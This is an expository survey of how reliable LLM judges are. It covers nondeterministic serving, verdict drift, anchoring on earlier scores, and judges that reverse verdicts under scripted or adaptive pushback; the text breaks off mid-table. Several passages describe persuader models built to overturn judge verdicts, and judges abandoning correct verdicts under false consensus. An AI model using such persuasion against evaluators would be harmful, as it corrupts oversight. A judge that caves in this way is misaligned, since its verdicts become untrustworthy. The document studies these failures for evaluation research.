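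Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens, as Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. When the company switched to software whose results don't depend on batch size, it got the same completion every time.

Rounding differences are so small that they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose such a near-tie occurs at one token in 1,000. A judge that replies with a single letter then has a 0.1 percent chance of a near-tie, while a judge that writes a 500-token rationale has a 39 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Many of these near-ties will change only the wording, but some will lead to a different verdict.

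Other users' requests can also affect the calculation more directly. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks, called experts. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some designs, an expert can accept only a limited number of tokens from each batch. If tokens from other requests have filled an expert, a token that would normally go there may have to skip it.

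It is unclear how much this affects judges in practice. The data company Scale AI saw its judge metrics change by 10 to 15 percent from one day to the next, and attributed this partly to expert routing. But it notes that providers keep changing their models, and its results don't separate the two causes. Averaging three judges with differently worded prompts reduced the variance by at least half.

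### What deterministic serving costs

Server software can avoid batch effects by always adding numbers in the same order, but it then loses the speed gained from adapting to the batch. In Thinking Machines' 2025 test, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, the server's output fell by 56 percent, because every request in the batch had to use the slower software. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent.

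Their own system, CoRun, keeps the fast software and fixes the batch size instead. It reads each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy tokens while it generates the replies. CoRun processed 15 to 324 percent more output than software that fixes the order of additions. It works best when the server is busy, as in a large evaluation of thousands of items. With only one active request and a lot of padding, it was slower than the alternative.

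*EigenAI* (2026) reports a much smaller slowdown, about 1.8 percent more latency. These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they don't establish how much determinism slows inference in general.

Fixing the batch effect may not be enough, because servers also split long prompts into pieces and reuse calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text. Reuse matters especially for judges because an evaluation often sends the same rubric hundreds of times. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two popular server programs, vLLM and SGLang, under these conditions. Three of the four configurations always produced identical logits with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B.

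Vosti, the server program that Qin and colleagues built, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. However, it was slower than the ordinary modes and runs on only one graphics processor at a time. Evaluators who host an open judge model themselves can choose software like this, but customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider offers.

### An unchanged rerun of Arena-Hard

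*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much verdicts vary on a hosted model at temperature zero. The study used 500 maths and coding prompts from Arena-Hard, each with two fixed answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. The judge, a pinned version of GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers in both orders. Each time, it gave one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win, loss or tie for GPT-4.1 mini.

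Yorke ran the default setup three times on one day in October 2026. GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2 percent of the prompts changed outcome between any two runs. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0 percent of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

Outcomes changed most often in close comparisons. Of the prompts with an exact tie in a separate run, 43.4 percent changed outcome, compared with about 5 percent of those with a strong preference. Yorke also chose two models with nearly equal overall scores, which makes close comparisons more common. Each outcome also combined two calls, and a change in either could alter it. These choices help explain why the overall rate is well above those Ayyagari found at temperature zero, and why it would probably be lower for models of very different ability.

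Yorke also changed the judge's instructions in three ways: putting accuracy first, asking for only the verdict, and describing the task as coding assistance. This made eight setups in total, and the table shows five.

| Setup | Outcomes that changed on an unchanged rerun | Outcomes that differed from the default | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2% | n/a | n/a |
| Coding description added | 17.7% | 23.3% | +0.47 |
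| Accuracy first | 19.3% | 26.9% | −0.49 |
| Verdict only | 5.6% | 41.6% | −4.09 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 2.0% | 46.6% | −3.96 |

Some of the differences from the default would have occurred even with the same instructions, so Yorke subtracts the average rerun rate of the two setups. For accuracy-first instructions, 26.9 minus the average of 21.2 and 19.3 leaves about 6.7 percentage points. The same calculation gives 3.8 points for the coding description and 28.2 for the verdict-only setup.

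The verdict-only setups were much steadier, as expected from the arithmetic of near ties. But the default verdict-only prompt also left out other instructions, such as the one to write a reference answer first, so the missing explanation may not be the only reason. These setups also produced far more ties. In the default one, 43.5 percent of outcomes were ties, compared with 18.5 percent when the judge explained its verdict.

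Across all 17 runs of the eight setups, only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome throughout. (The other four prompts each had an unreadable verdict in at least one run.)

Yorke didn't trace the cause of the variation between unchanged runs. The model version, prompts and answers were fixed, so the most likely explanation is differences in how the model was served. The Coin Flip judges also changed some verdicts at temperature zero, but the order of the answers changed too.

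In one case from Yorke's earlier runs, the default judge's verdict reversed between May and August. In May, the judge strongly preferred a program that failed all three of its task's examples over one that passed them all. In August, it preferred the working program. The model name wasn't pinned in those runs, so the provider may have changed the model in between.

### How individual changes cancel in an average

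Between Yorke's first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. If every move were the same size, the average would change only as much as if seven prompts had moved in one direction.

Chance would produce cancellation on this scale. If m prompts each move one step up or down at random, the net movement has a standard deviation of √m steps. For 105 prompts that is about 10, or 2 percent of the 496 prompts compared. In a benchmark ten times as large, about 1,050 prompts would change, but the typical net movement would be 32, or 0.65 percent. A larger benchmark therefore makes the average more stable without making any individual verdict more repeatable.

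Changes cancel out only if they are equally likely to go in either direction. The verdict-only prompt lowered the score by about four points because its changes went mostly in one direction, and a larger benchmark would show the same shift more precisely.

The average can also stay stable when individual verdicts change for reasons other than chance. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in the May runs, the score moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3 percent of the outcomes changed. That is about 19 percentage points more than changed between the May and August runs of GPT-4.1.

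A one-point change between runs may not matter to someone who only wants to know how two models compare overall. It matters more on a crowded leaderboard, where the three default runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. Someone who uses the verdicts as training labels, or to flag unsafe replies, relies on each verdict separately, so it doesn't help them that changes cancel out in the overall score.

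## What later turns do to a first verdict

Sampling and rounding can change a verdict even when the prompt stays the same. In multi-turn judging, each turn also adds something to the prompt, such as a neutral request to look again, an objection from a user or a criticism from another model. These additions can correct mistakes, as supporters of debate hope, but they can also overturn correct verdicts, so whether a conversation helps depends on which happens more often.

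### When another turn improves accuracy

A simple model has only two states, a right verdict and a wrong one. Suppose a judge is right with probability p before a turn. The turn makes a right verdict wrong with probability a, and a wrong verdict right with probability b. The judge's accuracy after the turn is

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The turn helps only if b(1 − p) is greater than ap, which means p must be below b / (a + b).

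Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 items (p = 0.80), and a later turn makes 6 percent of its right verdicts wrong (a = 0.06) and corrects 10 percent of its wrong ones (b = 0.10). The judge loses 48 right verdicts and gains 20, so its accuracy falls to 77.2 percent. Accuracy falls even though each wrong verdict is more likely to change than each right one, because there are four times as many right verdicts.

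If a and b stay the same on every turn, accuracy after t turns is

pₜ = L + (1 − a − b)ᵗ (p₀ − L), where L = b / (a + b)

In this example, the limit L is 62.5 percent. Accuracy moves towards L, so the same conversation makes a judge less accurate if it starts above L and more accurate if it starts below.

| Turns after the first verdict | Judge that starts at 80% | Judge that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
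| 1 | 77.2% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 57.3% |
| 10 | 65.6% | 60.3% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and applied it to LLMs that revise their own answers to questions. They estimated a and b from one round of revision, and the formula then closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose towards the limit without passing it, so extra turns can help a model that starts below its limit.

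The setup Yang and colleagues used suited the model well. In each round, they asked the question again and showed the LLM only its latest answer, so there was little to make a and b change. A judge in a real conversation sees everything said so far, and some turns may put much more pressure on it than others.

### Nine judges under pressure

The broadest test of judges in conversation is *Jagged Judges*, a Meta study published in August 2026. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks. The judges decided whether a reply was unsafe, whether a text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, and whether a reply to a political question hedged or refused. Each task had two versions, one with two labels and one with a 1-to-5 scale.

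The researchers first recorded a verdict with no pressure, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They then counted changes from that first verdict. On the five-point scale, only a move of two or more points counted. There were three groups of tests:

- Trivial repetition: the judge received the same prompt again, the same prompt with a meaningless string added, or two opposing arguments in a different order.
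- Scripted pushback: the judge faced mild doubt, a counterargument, a contrary expert opinion, or a claim that three reviewers had all disagreed with it. This went on for up to ten turns. In one version, the script rotated through all four kinds.
- An adaptive persuader: another model read the conversation and wrote a new objection each turn, for up to ten turns.

Verdicts changed 2 to 9 percent of the time under trivial repetition, 25 to 71 percent under scripted pushback, and 62 to 91 percent under the adaptive persuader.

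The first of these ranges is the spread between models, and the other two are spreads between tasks. The 25 to 71 percent range matches the results for the false consensus of three reviewers, the strongest scripted kind, on tasks with two labels. The three milder kinds changed between 2 and 47 percent of verdicts, depending on the task and scale. The figure for the adaptive persuader counts a verdict as changed if at least one of three persuader models succeeded. The average rate across the persuaders after ten turns was about half.

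| Kind of pushback | Two labels, after 1 turn | Two labels, after 10 | Five-point scale, after 1 turn | Five-point scale, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert opinion | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| False consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Rotation of all four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
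| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Rotating the arguments worked less well than repeating the false consensus every time. The five-point verdicts moved more slowly than the two-label ones, partly because a one-point move didn't count as a change.

Rerunning prompts was a poor way to predict which judges would keep their verdicts when someone objected. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most repeatable of the nine judges, changing its verdict in 2 percent of trivial repetitions, but it changed 44 percent of its verdicts under sustained pressure. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was the least repeatable, at 9 percent, but it kept its first verdict under pressure more often than any other judge.

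Disagreement between the judges' first verdicts was a better warning sign. The less the nine models agreed on an item, the more often their verdicts on it changed under pressure, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 in absolute value. The consistency of judges' repeated verdicts on an item was a weaker predictor, at 0.42. Verdicts also changed more often where humans disagreed. On the two-label version of WildGuard, a safety dataset, the false consensus changed 37.0 percent of verdicts where the human annotators had split and 26.6 percent where they had been unanimous.

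### Borderline items and one-sided arguments

The researchers chose items that judges were likely to be uncertain about, which inflates some of these rates. To find out by how much, they repeated the two-label WildGuard test on 100 randomly chosen items.

| Kind of pushback | Borderline items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% |
| Counterargument | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Expert opinion | 20.3% | 12.4% |
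| False consensus | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| Rotation of all four | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| Adaptive persuader | 69.7% | 70.3% |

On ordinary items, scripted pushback changed roughly a third fewer verdicts, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective. This check covers only one dataset and one scale, so the correction for the other tasks could be larger or smaller.

Apart from the mild doubt, all the pushback also argued for the opposite of the judge's first verdict, even when that verdict was correct, and the researchers told the persuader to use whatever tactics worked. A reviewer in an ordinary pipeline would sometimes agree with the judge. The results therefore measure how well judges resist pressure and probably overstate how often verdicts would change in a cooperative discussion.

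*Jagged Judges* acknowledges that most judges in use today make one call and never face an objection. Its example of where pressure could matter is a moderation appeal, in which a user, or a model acting for the user, contests a judge's decision. An evaluator should expect one-sided arguments in that setting.

### Neutral requests compared with challenges

A judge could change its verdict because of the pressure or simply because it was asked again. Dutta and Moharir (2026) separated these causes in *Stability vs. Manipulability*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both at temperature zero, judge 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another set of open-ended prompts. After the first verdict, they either repeated the original prompt, made a neutral request to reconsider, or challenged the judge with doubt, an appeal to experts or an argument.

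| What followed the first verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 1.0% |
| A neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| A challenge that favoured the rejected answer | 49% |
| The same, with an appeal to experts | 74% |
| A challenge that favoured an answer chosen without regard to the verdict | 19.4% |
| The same, with an appeal to experts | 31.7% |

The neutral request left all 200 verdicts unchanged, so an extra turn did no harm by itself. It also corrected no mistakes, so agreement with human preferences stayed at 67 percent.

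The 19.4 percent figure comes from a counterbalanced test. In the main test, the challenge always favoured the answer that the judge had rejected, so any change of verdict looked like deference to the challenge. In the counterbalanced test, about half of the challenges supported the judge's own choice. If judges always sided with the challenge, they would change their verdict only when it opposed them. The rate of changed verdicts would then fall from 49 to about 25 percent, and every change would be towards the answer the challenge favoured.

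The results don't fit that explanation. The judges chose the favoured answer 51.3 percent of the time after a neutral request and 49.4 percent after a challenge. If the neutral request again changed nothing, about 9 percent of all verdicts moved towards the favoured answer after a challenge and about 11 percent moved away from it. That would mean the judges changed roughly one verdict in five, whether the challenge opposed their verdict or supported it.

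So the challenges in this test made the judges change their verdicts without pushing them toward a particular one, and Dutta and Moharir read the result the same way. This also makes the 49 percent figure look high, even for challenges that oppose the judge. An evaluator should treat it as a stress-test result, not as the rate to expect whenever someone questions a verdict.

In a further experiment, the judges faced three challenges in a row. After the first, which expressed doubt, 10.2 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's original verdict. This rose to 39.0 percent after an appeal to experts, then fell to 18.6 percent after an argument based on evidence. Nearly half of the verdicts changed at some point, but many then changed back, so the final verdict depends partly on when the conversation stops.

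The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify which verdicts were likely to change, because it was between 70 and 100 out of 100 for every item. Their explanations changed along with the verdicts. On average, the old and new explanations overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir suspect that the judges were justifying the new verdict after the fact. Low overlap is weak evidence for this, though, since a judge that had found a real mistake would also need a new explanation.

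### Whether harmful changes are worse than chance

In both studies, most changes made the verdict worse. In *Jagged Judges*, 56 to 63 percent of the changes under scripted pushback moved the verdict away from the correct label, as did 70 percent under the adaptive persuader. Of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pushback, only three had significantly more helpful changes than harmful ones. In the main test by Dutta and Moharir, 64 percent of the changes moved the verdict away from the answer people preferred.

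These figures seem to suggest that pressure makes judges particularly likely to abandon correct verdicts. But a judge that is mostly right has mostly right verdicts to lose. If a turn changes verdicts completely at random, a and b are equal, and the share of changes that do harm is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)) = p

If a judge is right 68 percent of the time, random changes to its verdicts will turn a right verdict into a wrong one 68 percent of the time.

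In the main test by Dutta and Moharir, 68 percent of the judges' first verdicts were right. When challenged, the judges changed 45 percent of their right verdicts and 54 percent of their wrong ones, so 64 percent of the changed verdicts had been right, as the paper reports. That is slightly better than changing verdicts at random. Accuracy still fell to about 55 percent, because wrong verdicts were only 1.2 times as likely to change as right ones. For the challenges to improve accuracy, wrong verdicts would have had to be more than 2.1 times as likely to change.

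How to interpret the Meta study's results depends on the judges' initial accuracy. For a given share of harmful changes, the last two columns of this table show the implied ratio of the chance that a wrong verdict changed to the chance that a right one did.

| Starting accuracy | Harmful share if changes are random | Ratio if 60% are harmful | Ratio if 70% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
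| 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 2.7 | 1.7 |

If the judges started at 80 percent accuracy, even the adaptive persuader overturned wrong verdicts more easily than right ones. If they started at 60 percent, scripted pushback was no better than random at overturning wrong verdicts rather than right ones, and the persuader was worse than random. A fairly low starting accuracy is plausible because the items were borderline.

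*Jagged Judges* concludes that the judges' tendency to give in outweighs any accurate reassessment. This is right about the effect on accuracy. Whenever more than half of the changes between two labels are harmful, accuracy falls, whatever the judge's initial accuracy. If 40 percent of verdicts change and 60 percent of those changes are harmful, accuracy falls by 8 percentage points. But the share of harmful changes alone can't show that judges respond to pressure worse than a coin toss would.

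By the same arithmetic, the more accurate a judge's first verdicts are, the harder it is for later turns to improve them. If the first verdict is right 80 percent of the time, another turn improves accuracy only if wrong verdicts are more than four times as likely to change as right ones. At 90 percent, they must be more than nine times as likely to change.

### Why ten turns can do little more than one

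The two-state model overstates the harm from repeating the same objection. With two labels, a counterargument changed 19.4 percent of verdicts on the first turn, and after ten turns 24.0 percent differed from the first verdict. The model assumes that every further turn changes any verdict with the same probability as the first, in either direction, so it predicts that almost 50 percent would differ after ten turns.

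The likely reason is that some verdicts change at the first objection, while many others survive any number of repetitions. Assuming that all verdicts are equally likely to change predicts a steady decline that doesn't happen. In the worked example, the fall from 80 to 77.2 percent after one turn is therefore more believable than the fall to 69.8 percent after five, at least if each turn repeats the last.

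The adaptive persuader is different because it replaces arguments that have failed. It changed 30.5 percent of the two-label verdicts on the first turn and 54.5 percent by the tenth, and the rate was still rising when the conversations ended. Limiting a conversation to two or three turns would protect somewhat against this persuader, but hardly at all against a script whose first objection causes most of the verdict changes.

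### The same disagreement, side by side

A judge can consider an objection outside a conversation. Kim and Khashabi (*Challenging the Evaluator*, 2025) tested whether the format matters when the arguments stay the same. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. For each model, they collected questions on which another model gave a different answer.

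They then presented the disagreement in two ways. In one, the second model's answer and reasoning came as a follow-up turn after the first model had answered. In the other, a new prompt showed both answers side by side and asked the first model to choose the more accurate one.

| Model | Switched after a follow-up | Switched side by side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
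| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |

Seven of the eight models gave up their own answer more often in the follow-up format. The difference was largest for the three Llama models and small for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini gave up its answer less often in that format.

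Kim and Khashabi also varied the follow-up, and the next table averages the results over the eight models. The first column of figures is roughly a in the two-state model, and the second is b. The last column is b / (a + b), the starting accuracy below which the exchange would help.

| How the other answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Helps if accuracy is below |
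|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| Follow-up with half the reasoning removed | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| Formal follow-up with the answer only | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| Casual, flat assertion of the answer | 76% | 93% | 55% |

An assertion without reasons was by far the most persuasive approach, but also the least selective. Full reasoning persuaded the models more often than partial reasoning, even when the conclusion was wrong. In a sample of 319 disagreements, the models gave way more often when a separate judge rated the challenger's reasoning as better than their own.

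All of these exchanges improved accuracy in the experiment. This is consistent with the studies in which pressure made judges worse, because Kim and Khashabi chose the questions so that about half of the first answers were right, and they made sure that the challenger was right whenever the first model was wrong. A real critic would often replace one wrong answer with another, which would lower b and make the exchange less useful.

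The experiment tested answers to questions, not verdicts on other models' work, but it suggests a practical way to use objections. An evaluator can put the critic's argument in a fresh prompt alongside the original reasoning, so that the judge considers the argument without receiving it as a reply to its own answer. Kim and Khashabi give similar advice to users who want to correct a model.

### What a critic does over several rounds

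In the debates that Ma and colleagues studied, the objections came from a critic model instead of a user or a script. The table shows how often the final verdict stayed the same after changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter. It covers one pairing on MT-Bench, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as both judge and critic.

| Change to the prompt | No debate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
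|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Second answer made longer | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 72.8% | 68.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Request to reason first | 79.5% | 72.3% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

After the first round, consistency fell by an average of 4 to 11 percentage points across all the pairings, depending on the kind of change, and further rounds made little difference. The pattern is similar for scripted pushback, where the first objection causes most of the decline.

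Ma and colleagues encouraged the critic to reach a different judgment from the judge's, and they strengthened its instructions because smaller models didn't criticise consistently. A critic that must find fault will object to good verdicts as well as bad ones, so its objections are less informative than those of a critic free to agree. The results are therefore good evidence against this form of debate but weaker evidence against debate in general.

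The choice of critic also mattered. After three rounds of debate, the same Qwen model's consistency under swapped answers was still 75.4 percent with Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, but 61.7 percent with DeepSeek-V3. In another test, the researchers used a critic they had modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. GPT-4o mini's consistency then rose from 79.3 percent without debate to 83.1 percent after three rounds.

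Meta-judges were much steadier than debates. On average, they were only 1.4 percentage points less consistent than a single judge, and there was no significant difference when the answers were swapped. This may be because a meta-judge hasn't already given a verdict and receives no counterarguments afterwards.

Lower consistency could come from added randomness rather than stronger bias. Each measurement compares the outcomes of two separate debates, and longer debates have more chances to diverge randomly. That would lower the score even if the judge's preference for the first answer stayed the same. Consistency also doesn't measure accuracy, so these results don't show whether the debates produced better or worse verdicts.

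### Showing the judge an earlier score

A judge's verdict can shift even when nobody objects to it, if the prompt mentions an earlier score. Pipelines that revise a text and grade it again often leave the last grade in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, with scores from 0 to 5 and a pass mark of 4. Some prompts contained only the text and the rubric. Others also included an attempt number, an earlier score and a statement that the text was a revision.

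The researchers drew the earlier scores at random, always below the pass mark, so they carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight judges still gave lower scores on average when they saw an earlier score. The mean fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by less than 0.1 for three of the judges. The share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fell by 22 percentage points.

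In a closer analysis of one text, GPT-4.1 assigned a 93 percent probability to a score of 5 when the prompt included no earlier score. When the prompt included one, nearly all the probability moved to 4, whichever of four earlier scores between 1.0 and 3.9 was used. The shift seems to have come from the presence of a failed attempt rather than the size of its score. Other details in the prompt may have contributed, since it also identified the text as a revision.

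The researchers then used real messages from a compliance system, with labels from human reviewers. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of these messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of the errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The classifier had labelled another 219 messages correctly, and for these the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. Its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these messages correctly without seeing a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18 percent).

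This result directly measures what happens when chained calls lose their independence. The second judge is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, but seeing the first verdict makes it about half as likely to do so. This happened without any conversation or pressure to agree, so removing the arguments from a multi-turn protocol wouldn't remove the effect as long as the verdict stays in the prompt.

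Two simple remedies gave mixed results. A warning to ignore earlier scores worked for GPT-4.1 in the labelling task, where its accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the wrong label. In a scoring test on one summary, however, the warning didn't reduce the shift. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the shift in that test from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

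### Drift across many items in one conversation

Some evaluators put many items through a single conversation to save tokens. Each item gets only one verdict and nobody challenges it, but the judge can see its verdicts on all the earlier items. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured the resulting drift with 12 models and more than 84,000 calls. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was acceptable or a meal was healthy.

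Each test item appeared either in a fresh context or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no" in some conversations, 90 percent "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest. A one-sided history shifted the next verdict in the same direction by about five percentage points on average. The standardised effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's verdicts already varied in a fresh context.

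Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and the position of the one-sided stretch in a long conversation didn't matter. Starting a new conversation every twenty items would therefore do little to prevent the drift. Mixing items that are likely to pass with items that are likely to fail should help more, but even an evenly split history made "no" more likely. Negative histories had about 1.5 times the effect of positive ones.

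Because 7 percent of the replies contained no readable verdict, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate. A five-point shift is much smaller than the changes a determined persuader causes, but it tends to push verdicts in one direction. As a result, it doesn't average out over a long run of similar items, and the order of the items can affect which ones pass. Temkit recommends a fresh context for every item.

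## Whether a repeatable verdict is a correct one

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses two judges to show what repeating a prompt can miss. Each chooses answer A half the time on the same item. The first chooses at random on every call, whatever the wording. The second always gives the same verdict for a given prompt, but half of the possible wordings lead it to A and half to B. If an evaluator sends one prompt ten times, the first judge will almost certainly change its verdict, while the second will return the same one every time. The second judge's verdict is just as arbitrary, because it depends on which wording the evaluator happened to write.

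### Four sources of disagreement

To separate these kinds of instability, Feng, Meng and colleagues combine many wordings of a prompt with both orders of the answers, and repeat each combination several times. Their total disagreement is the chance that two calls give different verdicts when each uses a randomly chosen wording and order. It has four parts:

U_total = U_prompt + U_order + U_int + U_call

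- **Prompt:** how far the verdicts under each wording, averaged over both orders, differ from the overall average.
- **Order:** how far the verdicts under each order, averaged over all wordings, differ from the overall average. This is the effect of position.
- **Interaction:** how much the effect of position depends on the wording.
- **Call:** how often two calls disagree when the wording and the order are both the same.

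The first three are average squared distances between sets of probabilities. For K wordings, the prompt part is

U_prompt = (1/K) Σ ‖Pₖ − p̄‖²

where Pₖ holds the probability of each verdict under wording k, and p̄ holds the overall averages. With two possible verdicts, each squared distance is twice the squared difference in the probability of choosing A.

Suppose a judge chooses A with these probabilities:

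| | A shown first | B shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Wording 2 | 70% | 10% |

The overall average is 60 percent, so two randomly chosen calls disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). The two wordings average 80 and 40 percent, each 20 points from the overall average. The prompt part is therefore 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The order part is also 0.08, the interaction is 0.02, and the call part is 0.30. An evaluator who only repeats fixed prompts measures the call part and misses the other 0.18.

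### Why a few repeats exaggerate the effect of wording

Suppose the wording has no effect and every call is a coin toss between A and B. An evaluator who tries each wording twice will get A both times for a quarter of the wordings and B both times for another quarter, so half of the wordings will seem to determine the verdict.

If the evaluator calculates the prompt part directly from the observed frequencies, it will be too high by an average of

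(K − 1) × U_call / (2KR)

where R is the number of calls for each combination of wording and order. The error shrinks with more repeats and grows with the judge's call variation, so it can make a noisy judge look sensitive to wording.

The error arises because the direct calculation in effect compares each call with itself, and a call always matches itself. Feng, Meng and colleagues remove it by counting agreement only between different calls. As a check, they gave a Qwen judge identical prompts labelled as different wordings, so the true value of the prompt part was zero. With two calls per combination, the direct estimate was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005.

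The correction can reverse a comparison between judges. On 50 items, Qwen3.6 first seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 versus 0.019), but after correction it seemed less sensitive (0.005 versus 0.018). The margin of error for the difference just includes zero once it allows for the choice of items. Variation between calls made up 76 percent of Qwen's total disagreement, while order was the largest part for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Rerunning the same prompt would therefore reveal most of Qwen's instability but miss the largest source of it in the other two.

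### What a lower temperature does to each part

The main experiment used 40 items from LLMBar and JudgeBench, 48 wordings and both orders, with four calls for each combination. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call variation | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Prompt dependence, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Prompt dependence, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
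| Order dependence | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Lowering the temperature almost eliminated variation between repeated calls but made the judge nearly five times as dependent on the prompt's wording. The uncorrected estimate of this dependence barely changed. At temperature 1, about 0.043 of that estimate is error from having too few repeats (47 × 0.354 / 384), and as this error disappeared, the real dependence grew by almost the same amount.

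Gemma 4 showed smaller changes in the same directions. Its call variation fell by 0.045 and its prompt dependence rose by 0.014. Prompt dependence also rose for both models in further tests with 320 new items and 24 new wordings.

A model with just two wordings explains how this can happen. Suppose the first wording gives A a logit that is higher than B's by a, and the second gives B the same advantage. At temperature T, the judge chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a/T)) under the first wording and 1 / (1 + e^(a/T)) under the second. The two parts are then

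U_prompt = ½ tanh²(a / 2T) and U_call = ½ / cosh²(a / 2T)

and they always add up to ½. The next table uses a = 0.4, the same gap as in the earlier example of logits 2.0 and 1.6.

| Temperature | Chooses A, wording 1 | Chooses A, wording 2 | Call variation | Prompt dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0 | almost 0.50 |

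At temperature 1, this judge behaves much like the coin-tossing judge at the start of the section. At a temperature near zero, it behaves like the judge whose verdict depends entirely on the wording, even though its underlying preferences are the same.

If both wordings favour the same answer, lowering the temperature makes their verdicts agree more often. This must have been common in the experiment, because the chance that two Qwen calls with different wordings agreed rose from 57 to 71 percent at the lower temperature. But most of the remaining disagreement came from the wording and the order, and repeating one prompt can't detect that disagreement or average it out.

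### Thinking and worked examples

Letting a judge think before it answers can make its verdicts less repeatable. In a small test on 32 items from RewardBench 2, Feng, Meng and colleagues let Gemma 4 think for up to 1,024 tokens. Its call variation rose from 0.013 to 0.093, while its votes moved closer to the correct answers on average. The increase in call variation held up on 80 new items, but the evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker. If that gain is real, an evaluator who chose between the two setups on repeatability alone would have given up some accuracy.

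When the researchers gave Qwen prompts with worked examples instead of paraphrases of one instruction, its prompt dependence fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but its order dependence rose from 0.098 to 0.167. A test that only reworded the prompt would have shown an improvement.

### How the rule for ties changes measured accuracy

Feng, Meng and colleagues took votes over four calls, using two wordings with each order of the answers, to balance out position bias. Under their strict rule, an answer wins only if it gets more votes than any other outcome. A judge that always picks the first answer gives each answer two votes, so the vote is always tied.

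Their calculations show that a judge can become less variable while the correct answer wins fewer votes. Both judges in this table choose the correct answer on 60 percent of calls.

| Chance of a correct verdict on each call | Correct answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins | Correct if a coin breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
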